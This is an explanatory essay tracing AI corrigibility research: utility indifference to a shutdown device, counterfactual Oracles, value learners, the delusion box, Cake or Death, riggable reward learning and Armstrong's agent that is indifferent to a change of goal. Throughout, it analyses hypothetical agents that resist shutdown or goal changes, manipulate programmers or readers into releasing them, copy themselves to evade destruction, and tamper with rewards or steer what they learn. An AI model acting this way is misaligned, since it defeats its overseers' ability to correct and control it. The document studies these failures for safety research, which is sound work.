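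Others worried that the AI would blow itself up. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Utility Indifference* summarizes the idea as making the explosion equal in utility to no explosion "in any situation", which a reader could easily take to mean that destruction is as good as complete success. One commenter imagined an AI that gets 10 units of utility for curing cancer. It has an 80% chance of succeeding if it works on a cure, and a 90% chance of being destroyed if it tries to provoke its operators into destroying it. If destruction were also worth 10, provoking them would have an expected utility of 9, compared with 8 for working on the cure.

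Armstrong's answer was to give the AI the same utility for being destroyed as it would have expected if the explosives had failed. If curing cancer is worth 10, an AI with an 80% chance of finding a cure gets 8 whether or not the explosives go off, so it gains nothing by provoking anyone into setting them off. If it spent so much time on provocation that it could no longer find the cure, it would get 0 in either case.

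A more ingenious objection used a lottery. A ticket has a 99% chance of losing, which is worth −1 to the agent, and a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 99, so playing has an expected utility of 0, the same as not playing. Suppose the agent will learn at midnight whether somebody tried to kill it that day, and its designers have made it indifferent to the answer. It builds a helper that plays the lottery, which is drawn at 11 p.m. If the ticket loses, the helper tries to kill the agent. If the ticket wins, the helper sends the agent the money at 1 a.m. Meanwhile, the agent shuts its eyes and ears so that it doesn't learn the result.

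Because the agent observes nothing before midnight, the commenter put all these histories into one group. The ticket had won in nearly all the histories in that group where nobody tried to kill the agent, so their average value was about 99. The correction gave the histories with a murder attempt the same average. The agent therefore calculated that it had made a worthless ticket certain to be worth about 99, although it would almost certainly lose the lottery and die.

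Armstrong replied that the agent is indifferent only to X, the quantum event inside the detonator that determines whether the signal gets through. The helper could set off the detonator after a losing draw, but it couldn't affect X. By then the agent would have lost the lottery whether or not it survived, so both results of X are worth −1. A winning draw is worth 99. The scheme's expected utility is (0.99 × −1) + (0.01 × 99) = 0, so the agent gains nothing from it.

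The commenter accepted this. He said part of the confusion came from his grouping worlds by what the AI could observe, as Armstrong's LessWrong post had also done, while Armstrong's formal report grouped them by their actual history. But the answer also depends on X being independent of everything that came before. If the designers instead make an agent indifferent to something that people decide, such as whether to press a button, the agent's earlier actions can affect that decision. The 2015 paper on corrigibility describes a related problem, known as managing the news.

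During this exchange, Armstrong also considered whether someone could bribe the agent to stop being indifferent. The agent acts as if X = 1 were impossible, so it ignores a reward promised only if the explosives go off, and it gives full weight to a reward promised only if they fail, even in worlds where they go off. But it might accept money for pressing the detonator, since it could collect that whatever the result of X.

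### Changing utilities or changing beliefs

The designers could perhaps make the agent believe the explosion is impossible, instead of modifying it to act as if it were. A LessWrong reader proposed setting the AI's prior probability for every world with X = 1 to zero and scaling up the probabilities of the other worlds to compensate. In the detonator example, this agent also compares 10 with 9 and leaves the device alone.

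Armstrong agreed that the effect was the same but thought it unwise to make the AI believe impossible things. A very intelligent AI might deduce that people had tampered with its prior, work out why, and conclude that the tampering made it less effective. It would still prefer survival to destruction, so it might try to change its prior back. If the "impossible" event happened and the AI survived to see it, nobody could be sure how it would react. An AI with a modified utility function has none of these problems, because it can accept that the explosives will probably go off and still have nothing to gain by stopping them.

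In the 2015 paper, Armstrong added that "the button will never be pushed" is complicated to define in basic terms, whereas a single physical event on the wire is relatively simple. This is an objection to telling an AI that nobody will ever press its button, but not to the reader's proposal, which used the same event X as Armstrong's.

The same reader raised a more damaging objection to the original scene. Even if the AI ignored the explosives, it would still have reason to avoid alarming the guard, because he might have other ways of stopping it. He could phone someone in charge of the power plant, or there might be a second button the AI didn't know about. So the AI would appear to cooperate until it was powerful enough to survive everything else people could do, and by then its indifference to the explosives would hardly matter.

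Armstrong accepted that it might make little difference, though perhaps some, since the AI might deal with all the other countermeasures first and give people time to react. He said the explosives weren't an ideal example. Another reader pointed out that the AI might copy itself onto the internet simply to get more computing power, and destroying the original machine would then achieve little. Making an agent indifferent to one device doesn't stop it from acting against other safeguards or making the device irrelevant.

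### Answering questions as if nobody will read the answers

Armstrong had a better use for utility indifference in mind even in the 2010 discussion. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, discusses an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Such an AI might still choose its answers for their effect on the people who read them, and at worst might persuade them to let it out. Armstrong's 2015 paper mentions experiments in which Yudkowsky and, separately, Justin Corwin played a confined AI and persuaded people to release them, even though those people had a motive to refuse.

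To prevent this, Armstrong would pass each answer through a random process that has a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone sees it. The designers then give worlds in which people read the answer the same utility as worlds in which it was erased. The Oracle therefore chooses its answer as if nobody will read it, so it has no reason to include anything that would be useful only for influencing a reader.

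Suppose a machine scores each answer for accuracy even if nobody reads it. An honest answer scores 1. A slightly distorted answer scores 0.9 but is sure to persuade the reader to release the Oracle, which adds 100. An ordinary Oracle compares 1 with almost 100.9 and distorts its answer, while the indifferent one compares 1 with 0.9 and answers honestly. This works only if the Oracle has a reason to answer well even without a reader, which the accuracy score provides here. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) developed this approach into what he called a counterfactual Oracle.

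Indifference works better in the Oracle example than in the example of the guard with his detonator. An AI that ignores the possibility of being blown up becomes careless about what it leaves behind, but designers want an Oracle to ignore its readers. This becomes a problem when the answer would change the outcome. If people ask how many will drown in next month's flood, the Oracle predicts the number who would drown if nobody read its prediction. That is useful as a warning, but it will be wrong if people read it and leave the area. In a discussion of Armstrong's later LessWrong post *The germ of an idea*, a commenter made the more general point that the more an Oracle benefits humanity, the less relevant its predictions about a world without its answers become.

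In that post, Armstrong asked whether indifference could keep an AI from adapting to countermeasures in general. He considered an AI penalized for having too large an effect on the world. The AI might find a harmful outcome that incurs only a small penalty and aim for it. Armstrong suggested that the AI could instead calculate its impact as if it had no penalty. It would then have no reason to disguise its plans, so a dangerous AI would predict a large impact and incur a large penalty. One reader doubted that this would work, because an AI unable to take its own penalty into account could perhaps still predict what a similar AI without this limitation would do, and notice how helpful such an AI would be.

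## Why an agent that learns its values may steer the learning, 2010–2015

The AI in Armstrong's 2010 proposal keeps its original goals, except that it stops caring about one device. In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested that an agent could begin without a settled goal and work one out from experience. This is value learning, in which an agent acquires its values from evidence or instruction. Programmers who dislike what such an agent is doing can give it more evidence, much as Yudkowsky had planned in 2001. But the agent has to act while it is still learning, so it already has some values, and these may give it a reason to influence what it learns next. Armstrong later used the term motivated value selection for an agent's manipulation of its own value learning to suit the values it already has.

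### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's paper "Learning What to Value" (2011) argues against building agents that maximize a reward signal. Suppose a hospital robot scores a point whenever its supervisor presses a button, and the supervisor presses it after each successful operation. While the robot's abilities are limited, its best way to score is to operate well. A more capable robot could press the button itself or force the supervisor to keep pressing it, and its score would no longer depend on the patients. Hibbard's "Model-based Utility Functions" (2011) summarizes Dewey's conclusion that such agents will alter their surroundings to get rewards, whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted.

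Dewey proposed giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" instead, in words that LessWrong's entry *Value learning* quotes, with a rule that assigns each function a probability in the light of the agent's experience. Let a history *h* be a complete record of what the agent observes and does, including the future. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*h* ; *a*) × [Σ P(*U* ; *h*) × *U*(*h*)].

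The outer sum runs over possible histories, and P(*h* ; *a*) is the probability of history *h* if the agent takes action *a*. The inner sum runs over the utility functions in the pool, and P(*U* ; *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right one given *h*. The agent therefore scores each future by the values it would hold at the end of that future.

The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that can bring you a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose the drone estimates a 60% chance that you want the sandwich at work, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to your workplace is worth 0.6. If asking you first reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, because the drone will then deliver to whichever place you name. Its designer didn't need to know where you would be. Tyler and Welch (2011) discussed a draft online that April. According to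 its abstract, the conditions on designing value learners are in some ways less demanding than those on other approaches.

But the designer still has to write the rule for P(*U* ; *h*), and *h* includes the drone's own actions. Suppose your home is further away, so the sandwich arrives cold and a correct delivery there is worth only 0.5. If the drone asks a neutral question, it expects (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. If it asks a leading question that always gets the answer "at work", and its rule accepts any answer as proof of what you want, it expects 1. Dewey's formula allows a rule with this flaw.

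In *Value loading*, a text from FHI's wiki, Dewey listed defining these probabilities among the remaining challenges. He also asked whether a "correct" utility function was one that was true or that people believed in, and how to add utility functions that may have nothing in common. When the text appeared on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the inner sum depends only on the course of events, so it amounts to one fixed utility function written in a complicated way.

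That remark helps explain a value learner's behavior. The drone accepts your answer because its fixed function makes the worth of each delivery depend on what you say. For the same reason, it may try to get you to give a convenient answer. And if the programmers decide the learning rule itself was a mistake, the drone has as much reason to protect that rule as Omohundro's agents have to protect their goals.

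### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the same conference as Dewey's paper, described tampering in a simple mathematical form. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. The box is a program that turns what the environment sends into what the agent observes. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it.

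A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it will program the box to show a reward of 1. At first, it may not know whether it has a box. Let P be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P*r* + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, for example, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that it has one.

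Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would also delude themselves. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would use the box to make itself observe that goal, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Choosing this agent solves the tampering problem, but few designers have knowledge as their goal, and even a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to prevent changes to its code.

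Orseau and Ring's companion paper, "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents", considered agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can leave itself unable to pursue its utility function. In the delusion paper, the environment can rewrite the agent too. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so changing its code can only make it worse off. Ring and Orseau argued that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. They suggested that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

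A programmer who comes to repair the reward signal is a threat to such an agent. The stamp collector would accept an upgrade that doubled its output, but a machine that has set its own reward to the maximum has nothing to gain from any modification. Ring and Orseau studied idealized agents that are not computable, and they presented most of their claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. The inequality above still shows how easily an agent's evidence can diverge from what its designers care about.

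Hibbard attributed the problem to utility functions defined on observations. As an example, he wrote that his dogs were out of sight, and that he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't hear them. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the house, so a film of happy dogs would not have satisfied him. He proposed that an agent should likewise infer a model of its environment from experience and calculate utility from the state of that model.

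In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three on–off variables that normally follow a repeating sequence, with a 1% chance of departing from it at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but doing so doesn't raise its score. An agent that overwrites its observations misses the departures from the sequence, so its guesses drift towards 50% accuracy. Hibbard proved that the agent in this example doesn't overwrite its observations.

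Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't establish the result for agents in general. In an environment without chance events, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe it. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has any model. His example was the goal that "John Smith is healthy", which fails if nothing in the agent's model matches the description. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, his short restatement, illustrates this with somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

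Hibbard's paper also shows that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will choose not to. This is reassuring if the danger is that a machine will corrupt its own goal, but it makes the goal harder to correct if programmers gave the machine the wrong one. An agent that refuses to fool itself about John Smith's health can still resist anyone who wants it to care about somebody else.

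### Cake or Death

Armstrong's example of steered learning takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. In the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*, a LessWrong post of 2014, he said he had come up with the name during a discussion at FHI. The example was on LessWrong by October 2012, in the post *Cake, or death!*

An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. One utility function assigns 1 to each cake, the other assigns 1 to each death, and the agent gives each function a 50% chance of being correct. Before acting, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is correct. It will treat the answer as certain and act on it.

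In the naive version, the agent uses its present values to calculate the expected value of asking the programmer. If the programmer says "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected value of asking is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1. Killing three people without asking has a value of 1.5, so the agent does that.

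The agent has judged its later actions by values that it knows it will no longer hold. Omohundro's agents protected their goals for the same reason, but here the reasoning comes from a small error in the design of an agent that was supposed to learn. The correct calculation uses the probability that a utility function is right *in a given world*, and in a world where the programmer has said "cake", the cake utility function is certainly right. The faulty calculation instead uses the probability given what the agent knows now. Armstrong thought this mistake was easy to make without noticing, and criticized Dewey's paper for mixing the two approaches where an agent can't observe the difference between worlds.

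An agent that judges future acts by its future values will value the cake at 1 if the answer is "cake", and the deaths at 3 if the answer is "death". Asking is then worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

In the sophisticated version, the agent avoids this mistake, but it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would therefore lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain split, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it chooses not to ask and kills three people.

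This time the fault is that the agent's values change when it hears an answer, but not when it learns what the answer will be. The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. If it foresees the answer "death", asking is worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to get the programmer to give it. Armstrong warned that such an agent's sacrifices might include very painful effects on people.

More generally, if the agent gives probability *q* to the answer "cake", asking is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*). With its values fixed at 50–50 until it hears the answer, it asks only if *q* is below 75%. The last column of the table shows what not asking would be worth if the agent's values already reflected its forecast of the answer.

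| Chance of the answer "cake" | Asking | Not asking, values stuck at 50–50 | Not asking, values match the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

An agent whose values match its forecast never does worse by asking. If it is certain of the answer, it acts the same whether or not it asks.

### Conservation of expected ethics

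Ordinary beliefs already work this way if an agent updates them by the rules of probability. Suppose it is about to find out whether *o* is true, and this bears on some hypothesis *H*. On average, its later probability for *H* will be

P(*H* ; *o*) × P(*o*) + P(*H* ; not *o*) × P(not *o*) = P(*H* and *o*) + P(*H* and not *o*) = P(*H*).

The probability an agent expects, on average, to give a claim after seeing new evidence equals the probability it gives the claim now. LessWrong writers call this result conservation of expected evidence. The agent may change its mind a great deal, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Armstrong wanted the same to hold for values. If C(*u*) is the claim that the utility function *u* is correct, then for every action *a*, the average of P(C(*u*)) after taking *a* should equal P(C(*u*)) now. He called this conservation of expected ethics.

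The agent in the sophisticated version breaks this rule. It gives cake a 50% chance of being right, but knows that asking will raise this to 100%. An agent that followed the rule would raise the probability to 100% as soon as it foresaw the answer, and would then gain nothing by not asking. The rule still lets an agent learn if it considers both answers equally likely, because its 50% may go to 0% or 100%, which average to 50%.

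Some LessWrong readers thought that any agent using probabilities correctly would obey the rule automatically. In the comments on *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, from June 2014, Armstrong answered with the example of a child and a cookie. Taking the cookie becomes wrong only when the child's mother says it is. The child knows she will say so if he asks, so he takes it without asking. Armstrong agreed that this was a stupid way to reason, but argued that designers can easily build it into a machine, because a value learner's values follow whatever updating rule they give it. Designers therefore have to put conservation in deliberately.

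A reader of the 2012 post had suggested another solution. Armstrong's "world" includes only what actually happens, so a world where the agent doesn't ask doesn't specify what the programmer would have said. If a world also specified that answer, an agent that expected to hear "cake" would already know it was in a world where cake is right, and asking would only reveal an existing fact about the programmer.

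Armstrong's rule fails, however, if somebody combines a claim about values with a claim about facts. In the 2015 paper's example, the agent knows that it can produce either three of one thing or one of the other, and that it will find out which is easier to produce before it chooses. Its values are still split evenly between the two, so it expects to produce three of the easy one and get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable person is going to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will instead produce one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it would do better not to listen.

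The rule allows this because the statement favors neither cake nor death. The agent gives cake a 50% chance of being right both before and after hearing it. But the statement changes the connection between morality and the facts. The chance that cake is right goes from 50% in either case to 0% if cake is easy and 100% if it is hard. These still average to 50%, so checking the average doesn't reveal the change.

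Armstrong therefore required conservation to hold conditionally on any fact *h*:

E[P(C(*u*) ; *h*, *a*)] = P(C(*u*) ; *h*),

where E is the average over what the agent might learn after taking action *a*. The agent knows that after listening, it would give cake no chance of being right if cake is easy. By the new rule, it must already think so if it doesn't listen. It will therefore produce the hard thing in either case, and covering its ears gains it nothing.

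The June 2014 post has a harsher version, in which the agent gets only one attempt. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time. Overhearing the statement lowers the agent's expected utility from 0.275 to at most 0.1, so it would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker. One reader objected that a sensible agent doesn't wish it hadn't heard bad news. That is true of an agent whose goal stays the same, since not knowing that an investment is bad doesn't make it profitable. But in Armstrong's example the statement also changes what counts as success.

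Another reader imagined an AI persuading its programmer that starving children are a good thing, because this would be easier than feeding them. Armstrong thought the comparison suggested a link between wireheading and bad updates to an agent's values. Persuading the person who sends a signal may be harder to notice than rewriting the signal itself, as the agent does in Ring and Orseau's example.

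### Doubts about building such an agent

An agent could steer its learning without murdering anyone. Armstrong's 2015 paper suggests that it could put its questions to particular people, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words. It might also exploit the trolley problem. Most people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing somebody in front of it, so an agent that learns general rules from examples could choose whichever version supported the rule it wanted. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that the agent could change the order in which it processes evidence, and that programmers would find this hard to detect. In a 2016 post, *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can ask one of 100 people called Harry, who all say "cake", or the one Gertrude, who says "death", so it has a reason to look for Gertrude if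 deaths are easier to produce.

According to Armstrong, an agent that obeyed the conditional rule and judged its future acts by its future values would have no reason to do any of this. It wouldn't avoid free information about facts, values or any mixture of the two. But it also wouldn't have any special wish to learn its values. It would seek them out only to make better decisions, and if it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care whether they changed. (London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, take up the neighbouring question of whether refining one's values pays.)

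Armstrong thought designers might want a young agent to look for its values more actively than this. Adding such a wish would upset the balance again. For example, the agent might avoid someone likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because it would seem to be unlearning what it had learned. He hoped designers who started from the two equations could at least calculate the size of this effect.

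He did not know how to build the basic agent. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for the facts and the utility functions, then adjust them until they satisfied the rule. He wasn't sure this could be done in general, and thought extreme values might distort the result. He also suspected that the rule was too strong to be useful, because it covers every fact, and that it might have to apply only to a restricted list of facts. In June 2014 he had admitted that his intuition about which conditions were sufficient was "probably not reliable", because he had once felt the same about the unconditional rule. The second half of the 2015 paper describes a different design, an agent indifferent to changes in its values.

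### Riggable and influenceable learning

Five years later, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treated the problem more generally, covering agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximize it. Laurent Orseau, who had helped devise the delusion box, was one of its four authors. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever that parent says. Becoming a banker is the easier way to earn reward, scoring 10 compared with 1 for becoming a doctor.

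If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the expected result of the learning. The expected result is the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Here that average is the banker function if the child asks the mother and the doctor function if it asks the father.

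Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, it has a 50% chance of each answer, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines which career is right by choosing which parent to ask.

A process is uninfluenceable if such a fact always exists. Formally, each possible environment *m* must fix the probability of each reward function *R*, and the agent's probability for *R* after a history *h* must be

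P(*R* ; *h*) = Σ P(*R* ; *m*) × P(*m* ; *h*),

where the sum runs over the environments. The agent then learns its reward function only by finding out which environment it is in. This happens in the example if the child is sure that its parents agree. It is also close to what the LessWrong reader had suggested in 2012 when he wanted each world to specify the programmer's answer in advance.

Unriggability is roughly the equivalent for reward functions of the unconditional rule for utility functions, and it has a similar gap. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that its reward function will favour white,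 so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the statement about the hard option, the swap leaves the overall probabilities the same but changes how they depend on the facts.

According to a theorem in the paper, any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. This doesn't fix the chess player's behaviour, since two processes with the same expected results lead to the same best behaviour. The matching uninfluenceable process may also use reward functions that nobody intended. For the child with independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues construct a process that assigns a strange reward function to a world where both parents would say "banker": one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

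Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss by the standard of every goal it might have. Suppose the parents are certain to disagree, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point on either career's scale. The child still asks her, because the banker function then gives it 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would give it only 1 from the doctor function. Yet asking the father scores one point more on each scale taken separately. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

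They tested these ideas on a simulated robot in a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of the starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and each move subtracts 0.1. If the robot asks neither parent, it gives the two functions equal weight. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this robot with another whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her. They trained each robot 1,000 times.

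| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Its score by its own lights | Its score by the mother's answer | The other robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

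In the first row, the robot walks to its mother to hear something it already knows, because only hearing it changes its reward function. The second row is the sophisticated Cake or Death problem again, in which the robot avoids a question whose answer it can foresee, and it fails completely by the correct standard. An experiment with twelve squares and three learned policies gives little evidence of how often larger systems would do this, but it shows that ordinary training can find the strategy without anyone programming the robot to avoid the truth.

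Armstrong and colleagues showed that the second robot's method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Their example was an agent told to maximize a reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what was written an hour ago, the agent can't affect the reward, but if it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. The agent could instead be told to maximize whatever people *would* have written if they had never switched it on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but the note would not be evidence of what they would have written.

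The authors conceded that designers would have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They wrote that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They left open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to change.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a machine after seeing what it does. Suppose the agent's first hour of work horrifies the programmers, and they put a new instruction in the envelope. The agent follows only what they would have written if they had never switched it on. In that case they would not have seen its work and would have written something else. The agent therefore ignores the new instruction, just as it ignores a note it wrote itself.

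## Armstrong's agent that is indifferent to a change of values

In 2014 Armstrong designed an agent whose goal its programmers could replace at any time, unlike the agent with the envelope, which ignores its programmers' corrections. He adapted his 2010 method for making an AI indifferent to an explosion. The agent loses nothing when its programmers swap one utility function for another, and gains nothing by getting them to do so.

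### The price of a new goal

Armstrong introduced the idea on LessWrong, in *Proper value learning through indifference*, with an example about charity. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. A friend wants him to switch to Oxfam. If the friend offers to give the foundation £10 a day in his place, the donor gains by switching, because in his view his own £10 still does as much good at Oxfam as £1 would at the foundation. If the friend offers £9, the two gifts together do exactly as much good as his original gift, so he is indifferent between switching and not switching.

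Armstrong then asked how much compensation somebody would need to accept a change of values. Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer if the compensation equals the difference in value, judged by his present values, between what he would do as himself and what he would do as a murderer. The designers of an artificial agent can give it this compensation as utility.

Armstrong's first formula took this literally. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *v* the new one. After a change, the formula gave the agent *v*, plus the value of *u* it would have expected if the change had failed, minus the value of *u* it expected given the change. This goes wrong if *v* is *u* with 10 taken off every outcome. The agent behaves the same under either function, so the two corrections cancel and the agent loses 10 if the change goes through. If *v* is *u* with 10 added, the agent will sacrifice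 up to 10 to bring the change about. Armstrong therefore changed the formula to subtract the expected value of *v* instead of *u*, because the agent is scored by *v* after the change.

### The rule and the theorem

In the 2015 paper on motivated value selection, Armstrong calls the agent's overall score U. Before the change, U is *u* plus a constant C. When the agent receives the signal to change, U becomes

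U = *v* − E(*v* ; *u*→*v*) + E(*u* ; *u*→*u*) + C.

The agent now pursues *v*. E(*v* ; *u*→*v*) is the amount of *v* it expects after the change, and subtracting it cancels what the agent would gain from its new goal. E(*u* ; *u*→*u*) is the amount of *u* it would have expected if the change had failed, and adding it compensates the agent for giving up its old goal. C contains the corrections from earlier changes.

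Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on *u* if its goal stays the same and 4 on *v* if its goal changes. After the change, its score is *v* − 4 + 10, or *v* + 6, so it expects 10 either way. It would expect only 9 if it gave up 1 point to block the signal or to get it sent, so it does neither.

Once the agent has switched, it can't change the 4 or the 10. If it then gets 5 by *v* instead of 4, its score is 11, so it has an ordinary reason to pursue *v* well. If the programmers later replace *v* with a third function *w*, when the agent expects 4 by *v* and 7 by *w*, its score becomes *w* − 7 + 4 + 6 = *w* + 3, which it again expects to come to 10.

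Armstrong had checked the technical side in an earlier LessWrong post, *An extended class of utility functions*. A reader tested his understanding of the post with an example in which an agent can take a certain $49 or bet on a coin flip that pays $100 on tails and nothing on heads. The agent bets, because $50 on average is more than $49. Its designers then add $50 if the coin lands heads and take away $50 if it lands tails. The agent still bets, but how the coin lands no longer matters to it.

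As in 2010, Armstrong sends the signal through a random device that almost always lets it pass, so that the agent can calculate E(*u* ; *u*→*u*). On LessWrong he suggested a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of failure. The utility the agent can produce also has to be bounded, and the agent has to predict how well its later self will pursue a given goal. Armstrong warned that this prediction runs into known difficulties, named after the logician Martin Löb, with systems that reason about their own reasoning.

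Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that the agent acts only to maximize *u* until the switch and only to maximize *v* afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. Armstrong proves the theorem with three lemmas.

According to Lemma 4.2, an agent that can choose between ending up with *v* or *w* is indifferent between them if the choice leaves it no better or worse off as measured by *u*. The designers subtract whatever the agent expects to get from a goal, so an easy goal is no more attractive than a hard one. This removes the Cake or Death agent's reason for steering its teachers.

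Under Lemma 4.3, an agent that knows it will soon have the goal *v* is indifferent to doing something now that would make *v* easier to achieve without affecting *u*. If the action raises its expected *v* from 4 to 7, the amount subtracted also rises from 4 to 7, which cancels the gain.

Lemma 4.4 shows that an approaching change of values doesn't make the agent hurry. At every moment it chooses the action with the highest expected *u* on the assumption that the next change will fail. Suppose the stamp collector can buy 5 stamps today or save its money and buy 8 next week, and its operators will change its goal to bottle caps tomorrow. It saves the money, even though it will start spending on bottle caps tomorrow and never buy the 8 stamps. When the change comes, the agent gets credit for the stamps it would have bought if it had stayed a stamp collector, so saving is worth 8 to it and buying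 now is worth 5.

### What the agent will sacrifice

An agent that plans this way does not value its future goal until it has that goal. The last row of the table is calculated in the same way as the others.

| What the agent does before the change | Expected *u* if the change fails | Expected score by the new function | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Pays 1 to block the change | 9 | no change | 9 |
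| Makes *v* easier to achieve | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Steers the programmers to an easy goal, *w* | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Ruins its prospects under *v* for a tiny gain by *u* | 10.01 | 0 | 10.01 |

Suppose a machine's goal is to produce planks, and its programmers are about to change that goal to protecting the forest. The machine doesn't log any faster because of the coming change, since it plans as if it will keep logging forever. But it doesn't spare any trees because of the change either, and it will fell the oldest oak in the forest for one more plank. The programmers presumably want the new goal because they think the old one was a mistake, so the machine is destroying something they now care about.

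Armstrong acknowledged that the agent would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, though he allowed that it might still be undesirable. Suppose the designers let the agent keep a tenth of what it expects from its new goal, so that it takes some interest in that goal beforehand. Changing to *v* is then worth 10.4 and changing to *w* is worth 20, so the agent is no longer indifferent and would give up as much as 9.6 to have the programmers choose *w*.

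### Why not let the agent treat values as facts?

A LessWrong reader noticed that the design doesn't satisfy conservation of expected ethics, because the agent keeps its old goal until the last moment even if it knows what the new one will be. Armstrong agreed, and explained that he had settled for an agent indifferent to changes in its values because he couldn't guarantee the stronger condition.

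Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked why anyone should give up ordinary probability for this. If the agent treated the right goal as an unknown fact, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, it couldn't change that goal by controlling what people told it, just as tampering with a forecast doesn't change the weather. Armstrong replied that this depends on how the designers define the fact. If something is bad whenever a human says it is, an agent can prevent it from ever being bad by killing all the humans. The designers could instead refer to what people would say freely and without manipulation, but then they would have to define "freely". Christiano thought they could point to a situation in which nobody was under pressure instead of defining the word.

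A commenter on the same post made the best case for Armstrong's method. Programmers of an early system can easily specify an input field where they type its goal, but they may not know how to specify what they really want. The system can tamper with the input field, but Armstrong's compensation removes its reason to do so. On this view, the method is a substitute for something like Yudkowsky's external reference semantics until somebody knows how to build such a semantics.

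### Who may change the agent's values

Armstrong didn't want the agent to accept every change, so it gets compensation only for changes made by a route its designers have specified, such as certain kinds of conversation with certain people. If a thief rewrote its goal by some other route, and the agent expected to achieve only 1 by *u* afterwards, it would lose 9 and so have the usual reason to resist.

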